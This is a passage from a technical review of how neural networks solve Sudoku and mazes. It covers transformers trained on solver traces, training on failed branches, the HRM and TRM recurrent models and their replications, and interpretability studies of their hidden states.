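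| 8,192 tokens | 99.97% | 91 |
| 16,384 tokens | 99.95% | 94 |

A limit of 4,096 tokens excludes more than half the training puzzles, so the network in the second row learned only from the easier ones. Yet the hardest puzzles it solved had traces at least 250 times longer than any it had trained on. Summaries split a long search into short segments that look much like those from easier puzzles. Raising the limit beyond 4,096 tokens changed the results by only a few puzzles, which could be due to chance.

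These results show that a model can solve nearly all of Sudoku-Extreme by writing tokens, but not that it can discover how to do so, since the solver supplied the complete method and the network learned to carry it out from 1.7 million worked examples. The text also becomes very long. Brösamle and Eckstein allowed up to 15 million tokens for each of the hardest puzzles, and the longest searches took more than 10,000 segments.

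### Learning from failed attempts

Training a model to copy a solver exposes it to many of the solver's failed guesses but gives it no practice at noticing and undoing its own mistakes. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models on the models' own failures. For Sudoku, they used 4×4 puzzles and Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters.

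The researchers first trained the model on 1,200 correct solutions, which fill in one cell at a time and repeat the whole grid at each step. The model then tried to complete the training puzzles, starting near the end of a correct solution and later from points closer to the beginning. A program checked every step. When a branch broke a rule, the program created a training example in which the correct response was to return to a specific earlier step. The researchers trained the model on these examples and the successful steps, then repeated the cycle.

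At test time, the model decides when to backtrack and how far. A program then deletes the failed branch from the context and inserts a short note about what went wrong. The best versions solved the following shares of 200 puzzles:

| Training | Mixed difficulty | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| No Sudoku training | 11% | 0% |
| Correct solutions only | 65% | 48% |
| Failed branches included | 82% | 66% |

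Practice at backtracking probably accounts for only part of the gain in the last row, because those models also got more training and saw more partly filled grids. Beresnev and colleagues also trained fresh copies of Qwen3-4B once on all the examples the cycles had produced. These copies solved 69% to 74% of the mixed puzzles, more than models trained on correct solutions alone but fewer than models trained through the repeated cycle.

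Accuracy dropped without the note about the failed branch, because a model that has lost the record of that branch can easily choose the same digit again. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries avoid this by listing only the candidates that remain.

When Beresnev and colleagues tripled the training on failed branches, the model backtracked to better points in its solution but usually solved fewer puzzles. It still had to find the right continuation from there. Lengthening each step with a short explanation in ordinary language didn't help in this setting. Accuracy on mixed puzzles was only 58% with failed branches and 31% without them. The program had checked the grids in the training data but not the explanations.

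Training on failures made a much larger difference in a task where mistakes are unavoidable. Beresnev and colleagues had a smaller model search for a path through a graph, showing it only the links out of its current node. It succeeded 3.8% of the time after training on correct paths alone and 76.5% of the time when the training included failed branches. In a Sudoku all the clues are visible from the start, so a model can replace some backtracking with better deduction.

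### What the comparisons separate

The evidence about filling order is the clearest, because Kim and colleagues changed only the order in which a trained model filled cells. The comparison between full and summarised traces is also fairly direct, because the six-layer networks had the same architecture, learned to imitate the same solver and trained on the same number of tokens. The large difference at long trace lengths therefore most likely comes from what stayed in the context. Beresnev's results are harder to interpret because the examples and the amount of training changed together.

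The effect of training on traces at all is even harder to isolate. Davis fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 puzzles without steps, while Brösamle and Eckstein trained their networks on more than a million puzzles with every step of a search. Wang's eight-layer transformer is a closer match to those six-layer networks. It had about 27 million parameters, somewhat more than they did, and trained on the full Sudoku-Extreme training set, but it scored only 16.9%. A lack of data is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between its score and theirs.

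A trace gives a model both a method to copy and thousands of additional passes through its layers. On mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues began to separate these two effects by training on traces from the wrong maze. None of these Sudoku studies included a similar test or trained a model on search traces from only 1,000 9×9 puzzles, the number Wang's recurrent network learned from. Models that write out tokens can solve hard Sudokus, but these experiments don't show whether they could learn to do so from so few puzzles.

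## Recurrent networks trained only on puzzles and answers

Brösamle and Eckstein's transformers solved nearly all of Sudoku-Extreme after learning to copy more than a million written searches. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues published in June 2025, learned from 1,000 puzzles and their solutions without seeing any written searches. It solved 55% of the test set, and a smaller successor solved 87% four months later. Both networks rely on an unusual training procedure, and researchers have since tried to work out which parts matter.

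### Two modules at two speeds

HRM consists of two recurrent modules, each a stack of four transformer layers. Unlike in a language model, every position can draw on every other, so a cell in the top row can use information from the bottom row. Each module has its own hidden state, with one vector per cell. If *L* is the state of the low-level module *f*, *H* the state of the high-level module *g*, and *x* the puzzle converted into vectors, the updates are

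*L* ← *f*(*L*, *H*, *x*) at every step

*H* ← *g*(*H*, *L*) after every *T* steps

A group of *T* steps makes up a cycle. After *N* cycles, an output layer converts *H* into a board. With *N* and *T* both set to 2, the modules run in this order:

```
cycle 1:   L   L   H
cycle 2:   L   L   H   → board
```

Wang and colleagues chose two speeds because an ordinary recurrent network's state tends to approach a fixed point too early, after which extra computation is wasted. In HRM, the low-level state is meant to settle within each cycle, then move towards a different fixed point once the high-level state updates. They took the idea from the brain, where some regions work on slower timescales than others.

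A segment is one run through all the cycles. Each new segment starts from the previous segment's final hidden states, and the network runs up to 16 segments per puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculates in *Less is More* that each segment applies 24 layers, from six module calls of four layers each, so 16 segments apply 384 layers using stored weights for only eight.

### Training without unrolling the loop

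Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. To do this, a recurrent network normally has to store its state at every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. HRM avoids this by cutting the backward calculation short in two places.

The first cut is between segments. After each segment, the training program compares the board with the solution and adjusts the weights immediately. It then detaches the hidden state, so the next segment receives the state as plain numbers and the program does not trace later errors back to the steps that produced it. The network therefore learns to improve whatever state a segment starts from. Bansal and colleagues trained their maze networks with a similar aim in 2022. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) compares the way HRM learns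 to recover the solution from a partly worked state to the way diffusion models learn to recover a clean image from a partly noisy one.

The program also cuts the gradient within each segment. It backpropagates through only the last call to each module, which is two of the six calls in total, and treats everything before those calls as constant. The justification for this one-step gradient assumes that the state has reached a fixed point.

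A single number is enough to show the idea. Suppose the hidden state is *z*, the update is *z* ← *az* + *θ*, and training can change *θ*. With *a* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1, the state goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards a fixed point of 2. Raising *θ* by 0.1 moves the fixed point by 0.2, because the change feeds back through the loop. The exact rate of change is

1/(1 − *a*) = 1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + …

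The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, so it predicts a move of 0.1, which is in the right direction but half the true size. For a state with many numbers, *a* becomes a matrix *J*, which describes how each number in the new state depends on each number in the old one. The exact factor is then (*I* − *J*)⁻¹ = *I* + *J* + *J*² + …, and HRM again keeps only the first term, *I*, so the predicted move can now be wrong in direction as well as size.

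Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM probably never reaches the fixed point that this argument requires. The program applies the approximation after only four module calls. In Wang and colleagues' example of convergence, which runs for seven cycles of seven steps, the high-level state is still changing noticeably at every step. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also found that the trained network violates the fixed-point assumption. The training may still work, since an inexact gradient can improve a network, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it to.

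### Learning when to stop

Running all 16 segments on every training puzzle would be slow, so HRM also learns when to stop working on a puzzle. After each segment, a small output connected to the high-level state estimates one value for halting and one for continuing. Training moves the halting value towards 1 if the current board is correct and towards 0 if it is not. It moves the continuing value towards the higher of the two values one segment later. When the halting value is higher, the program replaces the puzzle with a new one. Occasionally the program makes a puzzle run for a random minimum number of segments, so that the network also trains on longer runs.

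On Sudoku-Extreme, HRM's halting rule reduced the average number of segments per puzzle to fewer than two during training. The released code does not use the rule at test time and runs every puzzle for the maximum number of segments. When Ge and colleagues applied the rule during testing, it saved computation but did not improve accuracy. They also found that HRM solved some puzzles in only a few segments, and asked whether HRM is better described as a recurrent network or as a very deep ordinary one.

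### What HRM learned from 1,000 puzzles

With 27 million parameters and 1,000 training puzzles for each task, HRM scored 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% on Maze-Hard. Wang and colleagues also tested several language models and an eight-layer transformer without a loop, all of which scored 0% on both tasks.

In the introduction to the HRM paper, Wang and colleagues claim more than this, reporting near-perfect accuracy on complex Sudokus "using only 1,000 input-output examples". But the near-perfect result comes from separate experiments in which they used the full training set of 3.8 million puzzles. They say they did this to make sure training converged and to limit overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

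Wang and colleagues also trained the network on altered copies of the 1,000 Sudokus, in which they relabelled the digits and rearranged the bands of three rows. The network could learn from these copies that the digits are interchangeable, as are the bands, instead of having to discover this from the original puzzles. The maze score is a cleaner example of learning from 1,000 puzzles because the maze training used no such copies.

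On Sudoku, an HRM trained on the full set with at most eight segments also became more accurate when it ran for 16 at test time, without further training. Extra segments made little difference on ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because ARC-AGI tasks usually need only a few transformations.

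### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified HRM in October 2025 and called the result the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Decoding HRM's high-level state with the output layer gives a board close to the solution, while decoding the low-level state gives nonsense. TRM therefore treats the high-level state as the current answer, *y*, and the low-level state as working memory, *z*, an interpretation that requires no hierarchy or comparison with the brain.

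TRM updates both states with one network of two layers:

*z* ← *f*(*x* + *y* + *z*) six times

*y* ← *f*(*y* + *z*) once

The network receives the puzzle *x* only when it updates *z*, so its input indicates which job to do. These seven calls make one round, and a segment has three rounds. The first two rounds only improve the states. In the third, the program backpropagates through all seven calls, which makes the fixed-point argument unnecessary. This takes more memory than HRM's method, and the largest settings that Jolicoeur-Martineau tried ran out of memory.

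TRM also differs from HRM in training. It learns to predict only whether its current board is correct and halts when it predicts a correct board, so it does not need HRM's additional forward pass to estimate the value of continuing. TRM keeps a running average of its weights and uses the averaged network for testing, because HRM tends to overfit small datasets and then become unstable.

TRM scored 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 85.3% on Maze-Hard, using a different design for each. The Sudoku version has 5 million parameters and replaces attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which combines information across the grid using fixed learned weights for each position. The maze version has 7 million parameters and keeps attention. The attention version solved only 74.7% of Sudoku-Extreme, and an MLP version enlarged for mazes solved none of Maze-Hard.

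An MLP's fixed connections may suit Sudoku better than mazes because a Sudoku cell always interacts with the same 20 cells, while a maze's walls determine which of its cells matter to each other. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that an MLP for a 30×30 grid also has too many weights for so little data. Either way, TRM's best Sudoku score depends partly on a design that suits small grids of fixed size.

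The maze comparison between TRM and HRM is slightly uneven because TRM trained on eight rotated and mirrored versions of each maze, while HRM trained without them. It is unclear which network this favours.

### Which changes made the difference

Jolicoeur-Martineau ran ablations, experiments that undo or change one part of a system at a time, on Sudoku-Extreme:

| Version of TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
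| As published | 87.4% |
| HRM's halting method | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for *y* and *z* | 82.4% |
| No averaging of weights | 79.9% |
| Four layers, with three updates of *z* per round | 79.5% |
| *z* split into several states | 77.6% |
| Attention instead of the MLP | 74.7% |
| Two rounds with two updates of *z* each | 73.7% |
| One state instead of *y* and *z* | 71.9% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |

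Returning to the one-step gradient lowered TRM's score by 31 points, more than any other change, and brought it down almost to HRM's level. HRM's weaker results may therefore be due more to how it was trained than to how it computes an answer. The individual drops cannot be added together, because the seven changes that bring back a feature of HRM lowered the score by a total of 79 points, while the two models are only 32 points apart. Each change was also tested in a model whose other settings suited TRM. The table gives no range over repeated runs, so small differences, such as the 1.3 points for the halting method, may be chance.

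Networks with four layers did not generalise as well as those with two, even with fewer updates to keep the total depth about the same. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting on 1,000 puzzles, but says no theory yet explains why repeating a small network works so much better than building a deeper one.

Greater depth cannot explain TRM's advantage either. TRM solved 81.9% of the puzzles with 20 layers per segment, while HRM solved 55.0% with 24. Giving HRM 84 layers per segment raised its accuracy only to 62.3%. TRM's accuracy peaked at 42 layers and fell to 84.2% at 72.

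Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried several changes that did not help. Backpropagating through the last four calls instead of all seven brought no benefit. Replacing the fixed number of updates with a procedure that searches for a true fixed point slowed training and lowered accuracy, so good results do not seem to require reaching a fixed point. Removing the learned halting rule and keeping each puzzle in training until the network solved it also lowered accuracy, probably because the network spent too long on the same puzzles.

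### Does the hierarchy matter?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM's design in August 2025, before TRM appeared. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the foundation replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

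The outer loop, which carries the state from one segment to the next, had a much larger effect. Allowing two segments instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using the extra segments in training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Training the model to improve partly worked answers seems to have improved its first answer too.

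These experiments used ARC-AGI tasks, and the result may not carry over to Sudoku, where Wang and colleagues found that extra segments at test time help more. Ge and colleagues, who worked mainly on Sudoku, removed HRM's high-level module, doubled the low-level one to eight layers, and called it only once per segment. The simplified network performed about as well as HRM and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Wang and colleagues' transformer also had eight layers but no loop, and it solved none of the puzzles. On Sudoku, the loop therefore seems essential and the hierarchy unnecessary.

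A second state can add little to HRM and still be useful in a network with better training, such as TRM. Reducing TRM's two states to one lowered the share of puzzles it solved by 15.5 points, to 71.9%, which is still far more than HRM solved.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, suspect that TRM's separate answer state helps by limiting overfitting, because information can reach the output only through a state that changes slowly. When they trained TRM with a single state, it solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of the test puzzles by the end of training.

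To test this, they built a network with one state *s* and one update:

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* *f*(*s* + *x*)

The network also rescales *s* before using it. The rate *a* differs between the numbers in each cell's vector. Where it is 1, the new output replaces the old value. At the slowest rate, 1/49, the value moves about 2% of the way towards the new output on each call. The board is read only from the slower half of the vector. The rates vary randomly during training so that the network does not come to depend on their exact values. With the same data, number of parameters and computation, this network beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme and matched it on Maze-Hard. Two states are therefore unnecessary, although it may still be important to slow updates to the values from which the answer is read.

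### Repeating the experiments

The Sudoku scores have held up fairly well when other teams repeated the training. In the table below, the figures for Davis and colleagues follow from the error rates they measured, and maze scores count only the stored path as correct:

| Source | HRM, Sudoku-Extreme | TRM, Sudoku-Extreme | HRM, Maze-Hard | TRM, Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original results | 55.0% | 87.4% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
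| Davis and colleagues | 55.4% | 79.5% | 16.7% | 84.5% |
| *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) | – | 87.3% | – | 83.8% |
| Glass and colleagues | – | 88.3% | – | – |
| Hoover and colleagues | 54.6% | 85.7% | – | – |

Jolicoeur-Martineau also worked on *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, so its closely matching result is not fully independent. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) did the most careful repetition, in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*. They trained each network three times from different random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training) and did not use the test puzzles to choose settings or saved versions. The standard deviation across runs was 4.2 points for HRM and 0.7 for TRM, so the 31-point gap between them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

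HRM's score on Maze-Hard has much weaker support. The only replication in the table scored 58 points lower, perhaps because its training data also included rotated and mirrored mazes.

The point at which training stops can matter as much as the seed. Glass and colleagues tuned TRM's settings thoroughly, and their 88.3% comes from its best saved version. Its accuracy on new Sudokus collapsed late in training. Their schedule had 65,104 weight updates with 768 grids in each, so the network was shown grids about 50 million times, or 50,000 times for each of the 1,000 original puzzles.

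Results varied far more on Maze-Unique, the set of mazes with only one route. Neither HRM nor TRM has a published recipe for it, so Hoover and colleagues reused the ones for Maze-Hard:

| Network | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.0% | 33.9 points |
| TRM | 92.2% | 13.4 points |

Because no score can exceed 100%, TRM's figures imply that two runs solved nearly every maze and the third solved about 77%. For HRM, the best run must have solved at least 59% and the worst no more than about 20%. The 0.3% that Huang and colleagues reported for HRM on these mazes may therefore reflect an unlucky run or an unsuitable training recipe more than a limit of the architecture. Results vary too much between runs to rank networks on this set from one training run each.

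Hoover and colleagues also tested the networks with their halting rules switched on. On Sudoku-Extreme, HRM halted before the limit on 54.5% of puzzles and was wrong on 0.62% of those. If a user treated the remaining puzzles as abstentions, HRM would return a wrong grid for about 0.3% of all puzzles, compared with about 45% when it always answers. TRM halted before the limit on 85.8% and was wrong on 2.37% of those, or about 2% of all puzzles.

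Stopping early lowered TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme and raised it on Maze-Unique. On Sudoku-Extreme, accuracy was 83.8% with the halting rule and 85.7% with all 16 segments, so the network corrected some of its mistakes when it kept running. On Maze-Unique, accuracy was 96.4% with the rule and 92.2% without it, so in at least one of the three training runs TRM must have found correct routes and then overwritten them. Bansal and colleagues had seen similar overthinking in earlier maze networks.

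## What inspection of recurrent solvers shows

The scores of HRM and TRM measure only how often they reach the right board. To learn how they reach it, researchers have watched the hidden state while a network runs and changed it to see how the answer is affected.

### Watching the state and changing it

The simplest way to inspect a recurrent solver is to decode a board from an intermediate state with the network's output layer. HRM's training scores the board at the end of every segment, so a board decoded there is the one the network would have output if it had stopped. Decoding within a segment is less exact. Wang and colleagues first passed the states through the high-level module one extra time, so their pictures include a step the network had not yet taken.

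Researchers also plot the path the state takes as the solver runs. On Sudoku, each of HRM's two states has about 41,000 numbers, 512 for each cell. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the states vary most, and a plot usually shows only the first two, so states that differ in other directions can appear at the same point.

Ablation and patching test what a state does. In ablation, a researcher sets all or part of a state to zero. In patching, the researcher replaces it with a state recorded on another puzzle. If the answer changes, the state mattered. However, an all-zero state never occurs in a trained network's normal use, so the network may fail after zeroing simply because the input is unusual.

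### Boards that look like a search

Wang and colleagues saw signs of depth-first search in HRM's decoded Sudokus, where digits appear, break a rule and change again, and signs of parallel exploration in its mazes. After a contradiction, a depth-first search would return to the board from before the guess and never make the same guess from that position again. Digits that merely change are much weaker evidence, because the output layer picks the highest-scoring digit in each cell separately. If 2 and 4 have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift in the state can swap them without any guess or retraction. An uncertain network could mark parts of several maze routes for the same reason.

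A solver's decoded boards can look like trial and error even when it makes no guesses. *The Chaos Within Sudoku* (Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai, 2012) describes a solver that turns each statement of the form "this cell is 4" into a number between −1 and 1 that changes continuously. Each rule has a weight that grows for as long as the rule is broken, which eventually pulls the numbers out of any dead end. The equations contain no guessing or backtracking, and they reach a solution from almost any starting point. Yet on a famously hard puzzle with 21 clues, the leading digit in a cell changes many times before the solver settles, as it would in trial and error.

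Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, found that the boards HRM and TRM produce after one step already contain much of the final solution. They call these boards observational because the boards do not show which cells influence later steps.

### One blank cell, long plateaus and false fixed points

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested HRM on very easy Sudokus, made by blanking a single row or cell of a complete grid. HRM reached and kept the correct answer on only about 75% of them. On most of the others, it found the answer early and then changed it. In rarer cases, it never got the board right, even with one blank cell. HRM's design does not force it to preserve the clues, so it can overwrite those too.

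On Sudoku-Extreme itself, HRM did not alter a board once it was correct. Its training puzzles were all hard, so they did not include nearly complete grids. When Ren and Liu added a copy of each training puzzle with a random share of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared. The architecture can therefore handle such puzzles, but the original network had not learned a general rule for filling the last blank. The maze network in Knutson's study had a similar weakness and did badly when the start was not a dead end.

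Ren and Liu then followed HRM through individual hard puzzles. The error averaged over the whole test set falls smoothly from segment to segment, but on a single puzzle it usually drops quickly at first, stays flat for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. The average falls smoothly because these sudden drops come at different segments for different puzzles. If ten puzzles each jump from wrong to right at a different segment, the average improves by a tenth each time.

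They sorted the paths of the hidden state into four types:

- **Trivial success:** the network finds the solution within the first few segments.
- **Non-trivial success:** the state lingers around one point, then leaps away and reaches the solution.
- **Trivial failure:** the state wanders or oscillates without finding anything.
- **Non-trivial failure:** the state settles at a point that decodes to a wrong board.

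The last type ends at a false fixed point, where the board is wrong. Ren and Liu mapped one puzzle in detail and found both a correct fixed point and a false one. A run that started near the correct one reached the solution in one or two segments, while a run that started near the false one stayed there for many segments or forever.

To see what makes a wrong board attractive, they counted surplus digits. Each row, column or block adds one to the count for every extra copy of a digit. The order-2 Sudoku from earlier shows how a board can be a trap by this measure. On the left is its solution, and on the right the first two digits of row 3 have changed places:

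```
1 2 3 4      1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2      3 4 1 2
2 1 4 3      1 2 4 3
4 3 2 1      4 3 2 1
```

The wrong board has a count of 2, since column 1 contains two 1s and column 2 contains two 2s. Correcting only one of the swapped cells removes a duplicate from its column but creates one in its row and one in its block, so the count rises to 3. Correcting both brings the count to 0, but a solver that changed one cell at a time and accepted only improvements would be stuck.

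Ren and Liu found the same pattern between the two fixed points they mapped, with the count rising slightly and then falling to zero. They warn that it is premature to say HRM minimises this count. HRM can also change both cells in one pass, so it would not necessarily get stuck where a solver that changes one cell at a time would.

### Guessing or reasoning

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behaviour is closer to guessing than to reasoning, by which they mean approaching the solution gradually. They argue that most segments make no real progress during a plateau, and that the network solves the puzzle quickly once its state happens to be in the right region. They add that HRM benefits from several attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the number of attempts should matter less to someone who reasons carefully.

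A depth-first search would fail this test too. Its board stays wrong while it follows a wrong guess, and after the right guess, propagation can fill many cells at once, so the error would stay high and then collapse. The solver of Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai also wanders for a long time before finishing, although it follows fixed equations and makes no guesses. A search program that guesses at random can benefit from several attempts, since some runs happen to make better guesses than others.

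HRM's "guessing" must involve a good deal of constraint solving, because it solves some new puzzles within a few segments and a randomly filled board would almost never be correct. Luck may still determine the region of states in which its passes do this work.

A better test is whether a failed attempt changes what the solver does next. Depth-first search passes this test because it rules out a guess that led to a contradiction and moves on. HRM doesn't pass in runs that stay at a false fixed point, where it keeps producing a board that breaks the rules. These permanent failures are better evidence against systematic search than the plateaus are, but they don't show what happens in runs that escape a false fixed point, where the state might retain some information about what went wrong.

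### From 55.0% to 96.9%

If HRM's success depends on where its state happens to go, it should solve different puzzles from different starts. Ren and Liu found that adding noise directly to the hidden state usually disrupted it, so they varied the input and the weights instead. They relabelled the digits of each puzzle in nine ways, ran the network on each version and translated the answers back. Separately, they ran ten saved versions of the network from the second half of training, about 1,000 weight updates apart. They took a majority vote among only the runs that HRM's own halting rule had stopped.

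The table shows both methods with the original training and with the partly filled copies added:

| Runs per puzzle | Original training | With partly filled copies |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Two of the three changes add more when combined with the others. The partly filled copies add 4.9 points to a single run but 11.5 points when the other two methods are in use. The saved versions add 9.2 points on their own and 18.5 when added last. Relabelling adds about 18 points either way. Only the partly filled copies improved the network itself, and the rest of the gain comes from running it many more times on each puzzle.

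The gain from relabelling shows that HRM does not treat the digits as interchangeable, even though it trained on relabelled puzzles. Hoover and colleagues found that HRM rarely halts early on a wrong board. This is largely why the vote works, since a single successful run among many failures can be enough.

The pattern differed on Maze-Hard, where using several saved versions of the model raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while swapping the start and goal raised it only to 76.7%. HRM nearly always found a solution in the first few segments or not at all. In most failures its state kept changing, and false fixed points were rare. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring, since a vote could favour the stored path over other shortest paths.

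### What patching and ablation found

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared the released HRM with four networks of about the same size trained on the same Sudoku data. Two of these repeatedly update a single hidden state. The third, a plain transformer, makes one pass, and the fourth, a GRU, carries a state from cell to cell but reads the puzzle only once. On 500 test puzzles, the two single-state recurrent networks solved up to 51.4% and 48.4%, and the better one slightly outscored HRM. The plain transformer never solved more than 0.4%, and the GRU solved none. The scores for the two single-state networks are from the saved versions that did best on these same puzzles, and both networks' scores later fell by half or more, so the small differences between them and HRM mean little.

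Over 16 steps, the three recurrent solvers steadily reduced the average number of wrong cells. Rodrigues and Kang interpret this as iterative refinement, which seems to contradict the jumps Ren and Liu found. But Ren and Liu also saw smooth averages and found the jumps only by looking at individual puzzles, so the averages cannot settle whether the solvers improve gradually or in jumps.

On Sudoku, zeroing the high-level state at only the first step reduced the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, and zeroing it at only the last step reduced the share by 26.0 points. Zeroing the low-level state at any one step reduced it by at most one point. The high-level state therefore carries the developing solution from step to step, and the network can quickly rebuild its low-level state.

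Patching showed that HRM depends strongly on the state it carries between steps. When Rodrigues and Kang inserted the high-level state from a different Sudoku at step 4, the share of correct cells fell from 78.3% to 17.7%, even though the network had 11 more steps to recover. The output moved towards the other puzzle, and HRM changed some of the given clues. By contrast, the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues had recovered from a similar replacement.

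In mazes, the low-level and high-level states had different roles. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onwards. Zeroing that state at one step reduced it by at most 4.5 points, so misleading information did far more damage than missing information. Replacing the high-level state with one from another maze did little harm until the last step.

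This fits poorly with the idea that the high-level module plans and the low-level module works out the details. Miyanishi and Morimura found further evidence against it when they added noise to the high-level vector of one maze cell in TRM and measured how far the disturbance spread within a cycle. On average, 58% of the change stayed within one step along the route, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. The high-level module mostly writes information locally, and wider structure builds up over repeated passes.

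Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the hidden state. At the last step, the probes detected whether a digit was repeated in its row, column or block with about 88% accuracy. But removing the direction that a probe used affected the answer no more than removing a random direction, so the network may not use this information in the form the probe detects. The probe for whether a cell was correct reached only 82.5% accuracy. HRM gets about 82% of cells right, so always answering "correct" would score nearly the same.

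They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features. No feature corresponded clearly to a single Sudoku rule. The result was the same in an HRM trained with full backpropagation within each segment, so the one-step gradient is not the reason. These tools did not trace HRM's Sudoku method to a small set of parts.

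### Whether failed runs settle

The two HRM studies disagree more directly about failure. Ren and Liu describe some failed runs as settling at a false fixed point. Rodrigues and Kang examined 107 failed Sudokus and found that their states kept oscillating, while the states of 93 solved puzzles became almost motionless. Rodrigues and Kang present this as a counterpart to Ren and Liu's false attractors, but a state that keeps moving is not at a fixed point. Their curves average over all the failures, which could hide a few runs that settled. A state can also circle within a region that always decodes to a wrong board, and a plot of two components may not distinguish this from standing still.

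Studies of TRM also disagree about whether failed runs are stuck or unfinished. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* (2026) reports that failed runs on Sudoku-Extreme stay at stable, high-error attractors, and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* describes similar traps on several kinds of puzzle. However, in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs for 512 steps instead of the usual 16 on 1,000 especially hard Sudokus. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the MLP version, so more than two-thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished runs.

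In 99.3% of the attention version's late successes, the high-level state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step, then nearly stopped changing. This agrees with the sudden jumps in HRM. The attention version solved 875 puzzles, including 16 on which it temporarily lost the answer and then recovered it. On the 125 unsolved puzzles, the state was still changing at step 512.

Half of the 283 late successes came by step 62. If every remaining puzzle had kept the same chance of success per step, only about four would have been unsolved at step 512. Some of those runs evidently had a much lower chance of success than others, although the unsolved puzzles were not rated more difficult.

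*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why some runs succeed only after a long delay. It found that the states of several recurrent networks linger near saddle points, which pull a state in along some directions and push it away along others. Near a saddle, the decoded Sudoku is almost right but has repeated digits, and the decoded maze route runs into a dead end. Two almost identical starting states can leave a saddle by different routes and take very different times to finish.

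Lai and colleagues also observed saddles forming during training. They trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of eight equations with eight unknowns, each 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, many wrong answers were stable fixed points, which held the state permanently. After about 150,000 training steps, these wrong answers became saddles, and the network began to escape them and reach the correct solution. Whether a network stays at a false fixed point or goes through a long plateau may therefore depend on how well it has trained. This has not been shown for HRM on Sudoku.

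### What a decoded state lets an observer check

An observer can tell whether a Sudoku is solved at any segment by decoding the board and checking it against the clues and rules. The movement of the hidden state also helps, since in the TRM experiments it settled in the solved runs and did not settle in the others. However, *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) reports that TRM also settles on ARC-AGI tasks but solves only 1.3% of them. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that a circling state may be part of the computation or only leftover motion that dies out slowly.

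The board also omits much of what the state contains. Krishna and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring digits for each blank and had a program search for a combination that obeyed the rules. This solved 22.3 percentage points more puzzles than taking the top digit everywhere, so the correct digits were often still among the network's leading candidates. Part of the gain came from the program, which could solve every puzzle by itself if allowed all nine digits.

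Decoding is most informative when there are few possible answers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters that was trained with varying numbers of loops, so it could give an answer after any loop. On questions with a set of candidate answers, the model's probabilities favoured one candidate and then switched to another in 32% of cases. These measurements do not show why the preferred answer changed.

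A decoded Sudoku board also doesn't show why the network changed a digit. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares TRM's working memory to a chain of thought because it carries information about how the network reached its current answer, but that memory does not decode into a board. An observer can see that a 4 became a 2, but not whether the network had found a contradiction, which other digits depended on the 4, or whether it will try the 4 again. A written search trace records these things, although the maze experiments with swapped traces showed that a model's answer need not depend on them.

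## Later recurrent solvers that restart, branch or minimise an energy

Ren and Liu raised HRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 96.9%, mostly by running the network many times on each puzzle. In 2026, several groups built solvers designed to make repeated attempts, and the best solve almost the whole test set. These solvers differ in what they keep from one step to the next and in how they recognise a good answer. Comparing them helps separate the effect of the hidden state from the effects of search, training and built-in knowledge of the puzzle.

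### Training for stable states, then restarting

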